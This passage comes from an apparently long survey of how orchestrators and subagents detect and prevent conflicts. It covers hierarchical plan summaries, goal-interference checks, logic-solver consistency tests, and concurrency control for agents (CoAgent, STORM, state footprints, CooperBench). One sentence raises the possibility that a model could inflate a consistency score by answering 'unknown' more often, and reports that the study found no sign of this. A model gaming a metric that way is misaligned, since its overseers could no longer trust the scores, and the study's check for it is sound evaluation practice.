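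A coordinator then compares the summaries. A threat exists if one plan may destroy a condition that another may need. If one plan *must* destroy a condition that another *must* have, no further choice or change of order can resolve the conflict, so the coordinator discards that arrangement. If it finds no threats, the plans will work whichever options the managers choose, and it can stop. Otherwise, it can fix an order, rule out an option, or request summaries of the next level down, preferably for the plans involved in the most threats.

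At the top level of the factory, the coordinator finds that the plans are safe if the machines are serviced before production starts and production ends before the inventory manager moves anything. Nobody has yet had to decide which machine will make G. But only one manager works at a time, and looking at more detail lets the managers overlap. Clement and colleagues measured what this costs:

| Level of detail | Computing time | Time to complete all three plans |
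|---|---|---|
| Top level | 1.9 seconds | 210 units |
| Intermediate | 69 seconds | 180 units |
| Detailed | 667 seconds | 170 units |

The most detailed search took about 350 times as long as the top-level one and shortened the work by 19%. Most of the cost comes from the number of possible arrangements. If every plan has b parts, there are bⁱ plans at level i, and the number of arrangements can grow as

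k^(bⁱ)

for some constant k. Checking a single arrangement is much cheaper. With n plans and c conditions in each, it takes on the order of n²c² comparisons, or about 40,000 for 20 subagents with ten conditions each. An orchestrator that only wanted a warning about possible threats could therefore afford the check easily.

The savings depend on the problem. In a test on 24 evacuation problems, the best search that used summaries found the optimal plan for 13 within a fixed limit, and the best conventional search found it for 12. On most problems, though, the search with summaries examined between a tenth and a hundredth as many partial plans. With teams of simulated Mars rovers, summaries sometimes slowed the planner down because the solution was only found at a detailed level, so the work at higher levels was wasted.

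The method also covers shared resources. One rover can choose between routes whose peak power use ranges from 4 to 6 watts. With 3 watts available, every route fails. With 4, at least one works, and with 6, they all do. The coordinator can therefore distinguish a definite shortage from one that depends on a choice still to be made. A shortage would be definite if, for example, two shop features together always needed more memory than the server has.

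Summaries lose some information. Making H always requires M2, but the program labels M2 a "may" because it looks only one level down when it summarises a plan. The threat still appears, but the coordinator may take longer to find out that it is unavoidable. The quick test for definite conflicts also misses some conflicts that exist only among three or more plans.

In the shop, "speed up the checkout" is a plan with several options, one of which is to store a single price per product. U is therefore a "may" need of A's plan, while ¬U is a "must" effect of B's. A coordinator would find a threat whichever plan ran first, but could remove it by ruling out the stored-price option and telling subagent A, before any work began, not to rely on uniform prices. This works only if someone has listed that option and recorded U as one of its needs.

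*Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (De Silva, Sardina and Padgham, 2017) presents algorithms that derive summaries for more conventional plan hierarchies than earlier methods could handle. This removes part of the burden, but a person still has to supply the hierarchy.

### Interference between one agent's goals

A single agent's goals can also interfere with each other. Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that choose from a library of ready-made plans. A plan can set subgoals, each with its own choice of plans, so each goal has a tree of goals and plans below it.

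To test soil at a site, a Mars rover drives there, analyses the soil and transmits the results. Driving there makes the condition "at the test site" true, and the analysis requires that condition. If the rover also has a goal somewhere else and drives off before analysing the soil, the analysis fails, even though the rover could have achieved both goals one after the other.

To prevent this, the agent keeps summaries of each goal's definite and possible needs and effects. Once the rover reaches the test site, the agent guards the condition "at the test site" until the analysis is over. Before it takes a step towards another goal, it checks whether the step would make a guarded condition false and, if so, postpones the step. The agent does part of its checking while it works and, unlike Clement and Durfee's coordinator, doesn't search for the best joint plan.

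Postponing steps works for the rover because the guard ends. In the shop it would cause a deadlock, because the stored prices need U indefinitely. The guard would never end, so the discount codes would wait forever.

Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, proved that deciding whether a workable schedule exists for such a tree is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem in this class quickly. In one set of their experiments, several goals stored values in the same variables, and a goal failed if another goal overwrote its value before the first had read it. Despite the problem's worst-case difficulty, an agent that reasoned about these interactions consistently achieved all its goals and clearly outperformed an agent that did not.

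In a further experiment, Shaw and colleagues gave an agent 30 goals and limited amounts of five resources, and repeated each setting 50 times. When resources were scarce or moderately available, an agent that reasoned about them achieved 36–96% more goals than one that didn't, in about the same time. It started only the goals it had enough resources to finish, while the other agent started all of them and ran out. Claude Code's tailspin run failed in a similar way, when investigations used up the time for writing the program. But the researchers built the models for these experiments by hand and specified the resources each plan would need, whereas an orchestrator has to guess how long a subagent will take.

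These methods seem to have had little effect on the tools developers used. Winikoff's *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* (2011) still described agent platforms as "surprisingly naive in their handling of interactions between goals".

### Goals that clash only in some circumstances

Requirements engineers, who work out what a piece of software should do before anyone builds it, have studied goals that are compatible most of the time. Axel van Lamsweerde called this weaker kind of conflict divergence. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, illustrate it with the controller of a pump in a mine. The pump must be on when the water is high, and off when there is methane in the mine:

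G₁ = □(high water → ○ pump on)

G₂ = □(methane → ○ pump off)

Here □ means "always" and ○ means "at the next moment". The controller can satisfy both goals for years. They clash only if the water is high and methane is present at the same time. Such a circumstance is a boundary condition, and in this case it is

B = ◇(high water ∧ methane)

where ◇ means "at some time".

A formula B is a boundary condition for the goals G₁, …, Gₙ if it meets three requirements. Given the known facts about the domain, B must contradict the goals taken together. If any one goal is left out, B must be compatible with the rest. And B must not just state that the goals fail to hold together, since such a condition could be written for any set of goals and would explain nothing.

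The shop fits this definition. Under A's design, every shopper pays the stored price of a product, while under B's, each shopper pays the price that their code entitles them to. Both rules can hold as long as nobody uses a code. The boundary condition is that two shoppers with different discounts buy the same product. Either rule could then hold on its own, but they can't both hold. The orchestrator can use the boundary condition as a test case, and it needs to decide which rule should give way.

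Degiovanni and colleagues find boundary conditions automatically by using a tableau, a graph of all the ways a set of goals can hold together. Their program splits each goal into what must be true now and what must be true from the next moment on. It then deletes the parts of the graph that contradict themselves. Any situation outside the remaining graph violates the goals, so the program turns these situations into candidate boundary conditions. It has to check each candidate because some don't involve all the goals. For the pump, it produced a more general condition than the combination of methane and high water. Earlier tools could only handle goals that matched a fixed set of patterns.

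Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) replaced the tableau with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate formulas and keeps the most promising. It found boundary conditions that related methods could not produce and handled specifications they could not. But both programs require goals written in temporal logic, and people don't write briefs for coding subagents that way.

### From prose to checkable goals

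Language models can do some of the translation. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system in which an orchestrator turns a user's request into a hierarchy of goals and displays it for the user to correct. For a trip to San Francisco, the top-level goals might be a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. A language model rewrites each goal in a fixed format, with fields for things like times and costs, and attaches predicates that a program can check. For example, a program can check the goal "Have a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400" by looking up the route, the price and whether the booking is confirmed.

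Only after the user has confirmed the goals does the orchestrator assign them to subagents. While these work, a verifier compares their results with the predicates and computes a score for each goal:

S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

The number λ sets how much the soft constraints (preferences) count. In Zhou's example, the verifier finds that the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The system marks both goals, proposes repairs and pauses only the affected branches.

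OrchVis therefore prepares its predicates before the work starts but uses them to find conflicts during it. Checking the predicates against each other at the outset would be a natural extension, but it would not always be enough, because a goal's predicates may omit what makes it conflict with another goal. For example, a flight that lands at eight and a show that starts at seven can both meet their own requirements for price, route and seats. To detect the conflict, the system also needs a rule that the traveller must arrive before the show starts. Zhou reports no evaluation, so readers can't tell how often the model writes such rules or how many conflicts the verifier finds.

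Other systems check more of the plan in advance. In Xu and Tai's *Meta-Agent* (2026), a planner splits the task into a graph of agents and writes a contract specifying each agent's inputs and outputs. Before the work begins, a program checks that each agent is well formed and can start, and a language model simulates the agent on sample inputs to see whether its outputs meet the contract. If they don't, the system regenerates the faulty part or revises the division of the task. Xu and Tai report that it succeeded more often than other multi-agent systems on tasks including coding and reasoning.

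Such contracts suit agents that hand work to one another. In one of Xu and Tai's examples, an analyst, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer work in sequence, and each contract specifies what the agent must pass on. Parallel subagents may hand nothing to one another. In the shop, neither A nor B receives anything from the other, so each could meet its own input and output contract even if their designs conflicted. Finding the conflict would require a separate comparison of what the two contracts assume about prices.

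Xu and Tai also describe VeriPlan, a 2025 system that comes closer to the older planning methods. It translates constraints into temporal logic and checks a language model's plan against them. This could expose a contradiction between a subagent's plan and a constraint on the whole task, if the translation preserves both.

### Testing commitments with a logic solver

A logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, can compare statements directly. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used one to find contradictions between a language model's answers to related questions. They wrote 390 case files, such as scheduling problems and access rules, typically with about five questions each. For each question, the model had to say whether a statement followed from the file, contradicted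 it, or was unknown.

After each answer, the model extracts a commitment, which is the formula that must be true if the answer is right. An answer of "unknown" produces no commitment. The solver then tests

φ(P) ∧ ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₜ

where φ(P) is the case file in logical form and ψ₁ to ψₜ are the commitments so far. This has the same form as the test for contradictory subgoals, C ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ, with the case file in the place of the task's constraints.

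If the formulas can't all be true, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is contradictory on its own. Suppose a model answers that two meetings can overlap and later answers that a room never exceeds its capacity, but the two meetings together would overfill the room. Of the model's commitments, the core contains only these two. The model then receives the core and proposes a revision, which the system accepts only if the solver finds the revised set consistent. The system prioritizes revisions that withdraw as few earlier commitments as possible.

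The table gives averages for five open-weight models. Running time is relative to answering without a solver.

| Method | Share of question sets with consistent answers | Accuracy on single questions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Check only | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Check, then retry without the core | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Check, then repair with the core | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.51 |

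The improvement from 0.56 to 0.94 that Salla and colleagues report in their abstract is for DeepSeek-R1 alone. They also sampled 20 answers to each question and took the most common one. This took more than two and a half times as long as answering once and produced consistent sets of answers only 53–63% of the time, because it chooses the answer to each question without regard to the others.

A model could make its answers look more consistent by answering "unknown" more often, since that answer can't contradict any other. Salla and colleagues found no sign of this in the overall figures, where "unknown" made up 17–19% of answers both with and without the solver.

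The models often gave contradictory answers even when each answer looked plausible by itself, but an external check found many of the contradictions with moderate overhead, which is encouraging for subagents. An orchestrator could also use the core to identify which briefs to rewrite. However, Salla and colleagues tested answers from one model at a time to short questions about a fixed set of facts, so nobody had to work out which facts mattered. A brief such as "make the checkout faster" has no true or false answer from which to extract a commitment, and many of the constraints on how a subagent can carry it out are in the existing program.

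### Conflicts that a check on briefs misses

Translation into logic can miss a conflict if the model extracts the wrong formula. In a study by Salla and colleagues, two people checked a sample of extractions and judged 91–95% of them correct, depending on the type of problem. (The paper gives the sample size as 25 cases of each type in one place and 40 in another.) If the overall rate of about 93% also applied to subagents' commitments, and errors were independent, the system would correctly translate both commitments in a two-way conflict about 86% of the time, and all of ten commitments a little less than half the time. Briefs are vaguer than the benchmark questions, so the real rates could well be lower.

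Some errors raise false alarms, which an orchestrator can investigate, but others hide real conflicts. When extraction failed, Salla and colleagues' system defaulted to "unknown". They call this conservative, which is true for question answering because the model makes no unsupported claim. But a conflict check can miss a real conflict this way, because the solver never receives the commitment that might have clashed.

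Two correct formulas can also fail to meet. If subagent A's commitment becomes `one_price_per_product` and B's becomes `discount_depends_on_customer`, a solver treats these as unrelated statements that can both be true. It finds the contradiction only if someone adds a rule connecting them:

discount_depends_on_customer → ¬one_price_per_product

Someone can write this rule only after recognising the conflict. Classical planners avoid the problem because whoever writes the actions uses the same vocabulary for all of them. An orchestrator could give its subagents a shared list of terms, but it would have to know in advance to include prices and customers.

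In the shop example, even a perfect translation of the two briefs would contain no contradiction, because the conflict comes from a design that A chooses only after starting work. Many other conflicts arise the same way, since an orchestrator delegates partly to avoid making such decisions itself.

An orchestrator could run the check later, after each subagent has explored its part and written a plan but before it changes anything. Each plan would list what the work needs, what it will change and which conditions must stay true afterward. This would resemble how Clement and colleagues' coordinator requests more detail as it goes along. It would delay the work, because every subagent would have to wait until the last plan was finished. It would help in the shop only if A listed uniform prices as a need.

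Subagents make some choices even later. In the clog-cli run, two subagents clashed over a temporary test folder. Neither had any reason to mention the folder in a plan, and the clash arose only once both had started running their tests.

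## Tracking what subagents read and change while they work

A record of the two subagents' tool calls would have revealed the clash in the clog-cli run, because both subagents named the same folder. Subagents read and change shared state by calling tools. The runtime, the program that carries out these calls, can log what each call reads or changes. It can then detect that two subagents depend on the same thing without any information about their goals. Database designers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and several research groups adapted their methods to AI agents in 2026.

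### Dependencies and the precedence graph

The theory deals with reads and writes of shared objects, such as files, database rows or settings. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, set out the three classical dependencies between two agents:

- read-from: one agent reads a value that the other wrote
- write-order: both agents write the same object
- antidependency: one agent reads an object and the other then changes it, which leaves the first with a stale read

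A precedence graph has one node for each agent and, for each dependency, an arrow from the agent that acted first to the agent that acted second. If the graph has no cycle, the agents can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, and the parallel run is equivalent to running them one at a time in that order. A run is serializable if its outcome matches that of running the agents one at a time in some order. If one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to A, no order fits both.

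A cycle in the graph is a sign of possible damage, but it doesn't prove any occurred. Suppose agent A reads a status file, B overwrites it, A overwrites it again, and then C replaces the whole file. The graph has an arrow from A to B, because A read the file before B changed it, and one from B to A, because B's write came before A's. These arrows form a cycle, yet running A, B and C one after another would leave the same file, because C replaces all of it.

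### Two agents on a Kubernetes cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded a harmful cycle on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. Each program has a deployment, a record that specifies which image (packaged version of the program) to run and how many copies. A faulty release had left three deployments on a bad image, and agent A had to find and repair every affected one. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, one of the three services. A canary is a separate deployment that receives a small share of the traffic so that operators can test a release before everyone gets it.

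| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the deployments | A plans to repair three |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B takes the bad image as current |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that image | A's list is now out of date |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments | B's value is now out of date |

Both agents reported success, but the cluster was left with a canary on the bad image. Because the canary had no running copies yet, no alarm would go off until the next release sent it traffic. Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would have prevented this. If A went first, B would copy the repaired image, and if B went first, A would find the canary on its list and repair it along with the other three.

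The precedence graph has an arrow from A to B because A listed the deployments before B added one. It also has an arrow from B to A because B read geo's image before A replaced it. The runtime can find the first arrow only if it treats A's listing as a read of the whole set of deployments, including any that don't exist yet.

Giving each agent separate things to write would not have helped, because they already had them. A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one, so

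W_A ∩ W_B = ∅

But A wrote the image that B had read, and B added to the list that A had read. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code's agent teams, whose members share a workspace, to give each member a different set of files. This prevents overwriting, but an agent can still rely on an old version of a file that another agent has since changed.

### Locks, retries, copies and notifications

Lyu and colleagues compared several remedies on ten workloads. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a benchmark of Kubernetes incidents, and paired each with a second task designed to cause a concurrency error. They ran every pair ten times under each method with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. A result counted as correct if running the two tasks one after the other, in either order, could have produced it.

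**Locking** prevents conflicting access. In two-phase locking, an agent needs a shared lock to read an object and an exclusive lock to write it, and it keeps all its locks until it finishes. An agent holds its locks through minutes of reasoning, whereas a database transaction may hold them for milliseconds. Agents also tend to read widely at the start, so they lock much more than they use. In the canary case, both agents took read locks across the cluster, and after about 16 seconds each was waiting for the other. The runtime broke the deadlock by cancelling and restarting B's work. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other.

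**Optimistic control** lets all agents proceed and checks at the end whether anything an agent read has since changed. If so, the runtime discards the agent's work and restarts it. B had begun by reading the whole group of deployments, so each of A's three repairs changed something B had read. B lost about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds, although only one field of the canary was wrong.

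A retry uses more tokens when it discards more work. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that an optimistic method added about 8% to token use on one workload and had no clear effect on others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan's unit of work is a single step of reading, generating and writing, whereas Lyu and colleagues restarted whole tasks, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update, in which one write erases another, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

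**Separate copies** postpone the problem until someone merges the work. Coding agents often get their own git worktree, a linked working folder with its own branch. Lyu and colleagues did not test this method, but they point out that merge tools catch only clashes in the text, and that live clusters and many production databases cannot be copied. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds that agents in separate worktrees still share network ports, databases and external services unless someone separates those too. The temporary folder in the clog-cli run is a similar case.

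Two agents can do worse than one if merging their work discards edits. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a financial ledger, which a language model graded from 0 to 1. A single agent averaged 0.544. Two agents in separate workspaces averaged 0.456, because the merge kept only the later version of any file that both had written. Two agents that shared a workspace, claimed files before writing them and exchanged messages averaged 0.669. The shared workspace merged simultaneous edits character by character, so no text was lost. But Cho and Lee note that if two agents insert incompatible definitions of the same function, this kind of merge keeps both, and the program no longer compiles.

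CoAgent uses **notifications** instead. When one agent changes something another has read, the runtime sends the second agent a description of the change, and that agent decides whether its plan still holds. In the canary case, B learned that geo's image had changed, read it again and corrected the canary with one command. The correction came 6.4 seconds after A's write, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds.

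Notifying every agent of every change can produce an endless loop. Suppose x and y both start at 8, one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. Both write 4. Each is then notified that its input has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents at launch and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets x to 4, and the second, once notified, sets y to 2 and stops.

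The runtime also shows each agent the changes made by agents ranked before it and hides changes made by agents ranked after it. Writes take effect immediately, but every reversible tool has a procedure for undoing its effects. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, the runtime undoes the later-ranked one and applies both again in the right order. It holds back actions that can't be undone, such as payments, until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

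The table gives averages over the ten workloads, with speed and tokens relative to running the agents one after the other.

| Method | Correct results | Speed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | Close to 1 |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than without coordination | 1.04 | Substantially higher |
| Optimistic control with retries | Far more than without coordination | 0.93 | 1.83 |
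| Separate copies, merged later | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CoAgent's notifications | About 5 points below the reference | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and optimistic concurrency control caused 0.95 restarts. The 13% figure doesn't show how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work, because Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of tasks that would conflict.

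CoAgent's shortfall came from five of the 100 runs, in which an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make this mistake less often. CoAgent also requires agents to use tools that declare in advance what each call reads and writes, because a runtime can't determine this for an arbitrary shell command. A separate agent builds new tools on request.

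Lyu and colleagues define correctness for peer agents and explicitly exclude subagents that share a parent. Peers carry out separate requests, so any order is acceptable if every request could have succeeded in that order. An orchestrator's subagents may need to run in a particular order, or two of them may try rival solutions so that the orchestrator can keep one. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes choosing the kind of isolation based on how subagents depend on one another. Competing subagents, for example, would each get their own virtual environment, and the system would select the most promising result. CoAgent's figures show that notification can work between two agents, but they don't measure how well it would work for an orchestrator with 20 subagents.

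### File versions and intent annotations

STORM, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, introduced in May 2026, does have an orchestrator and subagents. A manager divides a programming task among "engineers" who share one workspace. Every file has a version number that rises by one with each change. STORM records which version of each file an engineer has read, and accepts a write only if

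v_observed(g) = v_current(g) for every file g that the engineer has read

The rule covers the file the engineer wants to change and any files it only read. If the check fails, STORM rejects the write and returns the current content of the target file, any changes to it, and a list of the other files that are out of date. It then briefly reserves the target file for that engineer so that two engineers don't keep invalidating each other's work.

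Liu and colleagues acknowledge that version numbers don't reveal incompatible designs, so they tell engineers to put a short comment above each block of code they change, with their name and the block's purpose, such as "validate numeric inputs before summing". An engineer who later opens the file can then see what each block is for.

STORM was tested with four engineers on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries whose working code the benchmark's designers had removed. The table shows the pass rate averaged across libraries, then the share of all tests passed, which gives more weight to libraries with many tests.

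| Model | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 63.8 / 24.6 | 82.5 / 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 / 34.0 | 57.4 / 16.7 | 70.5 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 / 26.8 | 44.0 / 18.5 | 63.2 / 32.3 |

STORM beat separate worktrees with every model. It also passed more tests in total than a single agent, but its average per library was lower with Qwen and DeepSeek. On PaperBench, where agents reimplement research papers, STORM with Sonnet led worktrees by only 1.4 points (74.1 against 72.7).

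Sharing a workspace does not by itself explain the gain on Commit0-Lite. Sonnet engineers who shared one and were only told to stay out of each other's files averaged 65.4% per library. STORM's lead over worktrees was largest on the libraries with the most interdependent parts, where STORM averaged 70.9% and worktrees averaged 36.3%. Its lead over a single agent, which averaged 59.5% on those libraries, was smaller there than on the others. Some of STORM's advantage may come from better planning. In one run, the STORM manager assigned two closely linked files to the same engineer and scheduled dependent work around that assignment, and no write in this group was rejected.

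Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, got better results from worktrees. On PaperBench, agents scored 63.3 with worktrees, 55.5 in a shared workspace governed by instructions, and 57.2 when one agent worked alone. Worktrees also scored highest on Commit0-Lite. The two studies differ on whether worktrees beat a single agent, but instructions alone did not score highest in either.

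Version checks also raise false alarms, because a version number changes whether or not the edit matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 16 database operations. In one, an agent wants to release a snapshot of data that has passed validation. Before it acts, another process either adds an audit note, which is harmless, or marks the validation as failed. Either change raises the version from 17 to 18. Across 1,600 harmless changes, a version check blocked the agent 80% of the time, while a check of the conditions that make the action safe, such as "validation has passed", never blocked it.

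Both checks blocked every unsafe action when the listed conditions covered the danger. But Zheng and colleagues also tested five unlisted dangers, and the condition check missed all of them. An orchestrator that relies on such conditions has the same problem as one that compares briefs, because somebody has to think of the relevant condition first.

The experiment also showed that the runtime should record which version the model has seen. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and that number sometimes happened to match the new version.

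### State footprints

STORM tracks files, but agents also depend on databases, web services and the orchestrator's plan. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, a proposal from October 2026, would have the orchestrator record everything a task reads and writes, wherever it is. They call this record the task's state footprint. It covers three areas:

- the agent's own state, such as its context and private files
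- the orchestrator's state, such as the plan and the status of each task
- external state, such as code repositories, databases and online services

Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, and the orchestrator must decide which task in each conflicting pair comes first. Nobody knows beforehand everything a task will read or write, so the orchestrator would add to its record as the agent works. A search would count as a read, even if it found nothing. Suppose one agent finds no uses of a function and deletes it, while another sees the function and adds a use. They edit different files and the merge reports no conflict, but the program now calls a function that doesn't exist. A record of the first agent's search would show that the deletion depended on the function having no uses.

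The main example in the proposal is a change to Django, a Python web framework. One task removes an outdated setting from a central component, and three others then update the code that uses it. Two of these overwrite each other's changes to a shared test file. One also reads the removed setting in rarely used debugging code. Running that task after the central change does not prevent the error, because the plan records only the order of the tasks, not what each needs from the others.

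Mraz and colleagues ran this task five times per set-up with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Running the subtasks in parallel, in the planned order, took about 40% less time than running them in sequence but broke the code. They then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies. The revised plan succeeded with both models. It was still 1.23 times as fast as running the subtasks in sequence and used a similar number of tokens.

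This shows that correct dependencies can make parallel work safe, but the planner learned them from a failure rather than from a footprint recorded during the work. In two of the other three tasks, the plans were faulty regardless of how the subtasks were scheduled, because the planners had too little information about the underlying problem, and footprints would not have fixed that. The proposal also does not specify how finely to track reads. Tracking whole files will raise many false alarms, while tracking individual functions requires the orchestrator to record far more.

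### Whether capable models need concurrency control

*Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) argues that many failures blamed on poor communication are concurrency errors. It calls for agent frameworks to detect conflicts and control access to shared state as a basic function. It also responds to the view that sufficiently capable models can settle conflicts themselves, for example by talking to one another.

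Their first reply is that as the number of agents grows, a conflict becomes almost certain, however good the model is. Cho and Lee give a formula for a simple version of this. If each of N agents independently picks one of K files, the probability that at least two pick the same file is

p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent picks one file at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% with two agents and five files, and about 87% with 20 agents and 100 files. An orchestrator can make these overlaps much less likely by assigning the files, and two agents can often edit the same file without harm.

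Yang and colleagues also argue that negotiation uses tokens, that developers can't inspect or debug coordination that exists only in a model's weights, and that the data needed to train models to coordinate don't exist. The last point is the weakest, since they later suggest how developers could train models on conflicts.

They also have weak evidence of how common the problem is. They attribute MAST's entire inter-agent misalignment category, 36.9% of failures in the older count, to stale reads and inconsistent state, but the most common failure in that category can occur when an agent works alone. Li and colleagues' count of uncoordinated writes in coding agents is better evidence.

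Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently in the canary case. That is true of B, which had no sign that the image was about to change, but it is less clear for A. A's final check listed the new canary, and A dismissed it as outside the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at its image. But better judgement helps only when an agent has the relevant information, and A could not have seen the canary if B had created it a little later.

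Mraz and colleagues expect stronger models to increase the need for control, because people will trust them with longer tasks, more parallel agents and more consequential actions. In their experiment, however, Opus's plans had fewer errors than Haiku's, partly because Opus split the work into fewer pieces.

The strongest evidence for tracking less comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early system in which agents chose their own tasks and used locks to avoid taking the same one. The agents held locks too long or failed to release them. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. Optimistic concurrency control was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks.

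Cursor then had planners divide the work and gave each worker its own copy of the code. It removed a central agent that had checked and merged everything, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Lin accepts "some moments of turbulence" when agents change the same code, and relies on other agents to fix the errors soon afterwards. The system made about 1,000 commits (recorded sets of changes) an hour at its peak and ran for a week without intervention while building a web browser. Its error rate stayed small and roughly constant, but Lin recommends a final round of repairs before release.

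Anthropic's team of 16 agents also coordinated with little tooling. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced a compiler able to build Linux for three kinds of processor. According to UT Austin, each agent worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository, and merged the others' changes before submitting its own.

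In both systems, agents built large programs without locks on every file or a record of every read. They still used version control, which keeps earlier versions and makes agents combine their changes. Nobody was using the software yet, so a temporary error did little harm. The case for CoAgent's stricter ordering is much stronger for a payment or a change to a live cluster, which may do damage before another agent can repair it.

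### Conflicts that leave no trace in reads and writes

A serializable run can still produce the wrong result. In the shop example, the graph has an arrow from subagent A to subagent B if A read the pricing function before B changed it. If B never opened the checkout code, where A stored its prices, no arrow goes from B back to A, so there is no cycle. The run is equivalent to A working first and B second, which produces the same wrong prices.

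Whether STORM would catch this depends on timing. If B changes the pricing function first, STORM rejects A's write to the checkout, because A read an older version. If A finishes first, STORM accepts both writes, since B hasn't read anything that A changed. With CoAgent, A receives a notification if B ranks before it, even if A has already finished, but receives none if A ranks before B. Lyu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that every agent can succeed in any serial order, and they class a case like this as a fault in the task specification.

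The simpler test from the UT Austin lecture would at least give a warning here. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, however, there may be no overlap, because each subagent can work in new files that the other never opens. In that case, the precedence graph has two nodes and no arrows, every version check passes, and CoAgent sends no notifications. STORM's comments would help only if one subagent opened the other's file. The mismatch becomes visible when the bird appears in front of the background.

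## Whether subagents find conflicts by talking to each other

In the Flappy Bird example, one message about the game's style could have prevented the mismatch. Several research groups have tested whether such messages help when two agents change the same program.

### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Both agents start from the same code, and each has to add one feature. Each agent works in its own container and sees only its own feature's description. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both finish, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the result. A small language model cleans up trivial clashes, such as formatting differences.

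The features are compatible, but they tend to need changes in the same code. For each group of related features, the researchers wrote a single solution that passes all the tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 28% of the tasks, and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents on 26%. When a single agent had to add both features, GPT-5 succeeded on 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 47%. The gap between pairs and single agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

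Khatua and colleagues also ran a small test with more agents, on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, some of this decline would happen without any extra conflict. For two independent, equally reliable features to both work 68.6% of the time, each must work about 83% of the time. Three such features would all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, but the sample is too small to estimate how much conflict grows with each agent.

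### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues repeated the tasks with messaging turned off to see what the messages contributed. GPT-5 succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks both with and without messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 27.3% without messages and 25.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

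The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when version control cannot combine two edits to the same passage. An ordinary merge produced a working program in 20% of GPT-5's tasks with messages and 14% without. But the difference disappeared with merge methods that could resolve more conflicts, because the agents had mostly used their messages to prevent conflicts that a merge tool could fix.

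Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination, which is agreement on where each agent will edit, from semantic coordination, which is agreement on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend a function in the template engine Jinja that groups items, for example users by city. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, off by default, that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The other had to add an option to reverse the order. Over ten messages and more than 3,000 words, they agreed on which lines each would edit. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent planned to include both options in its version, but it reported `case_sensitive` as on by default. Neither agent corrected the error, and the task failed.

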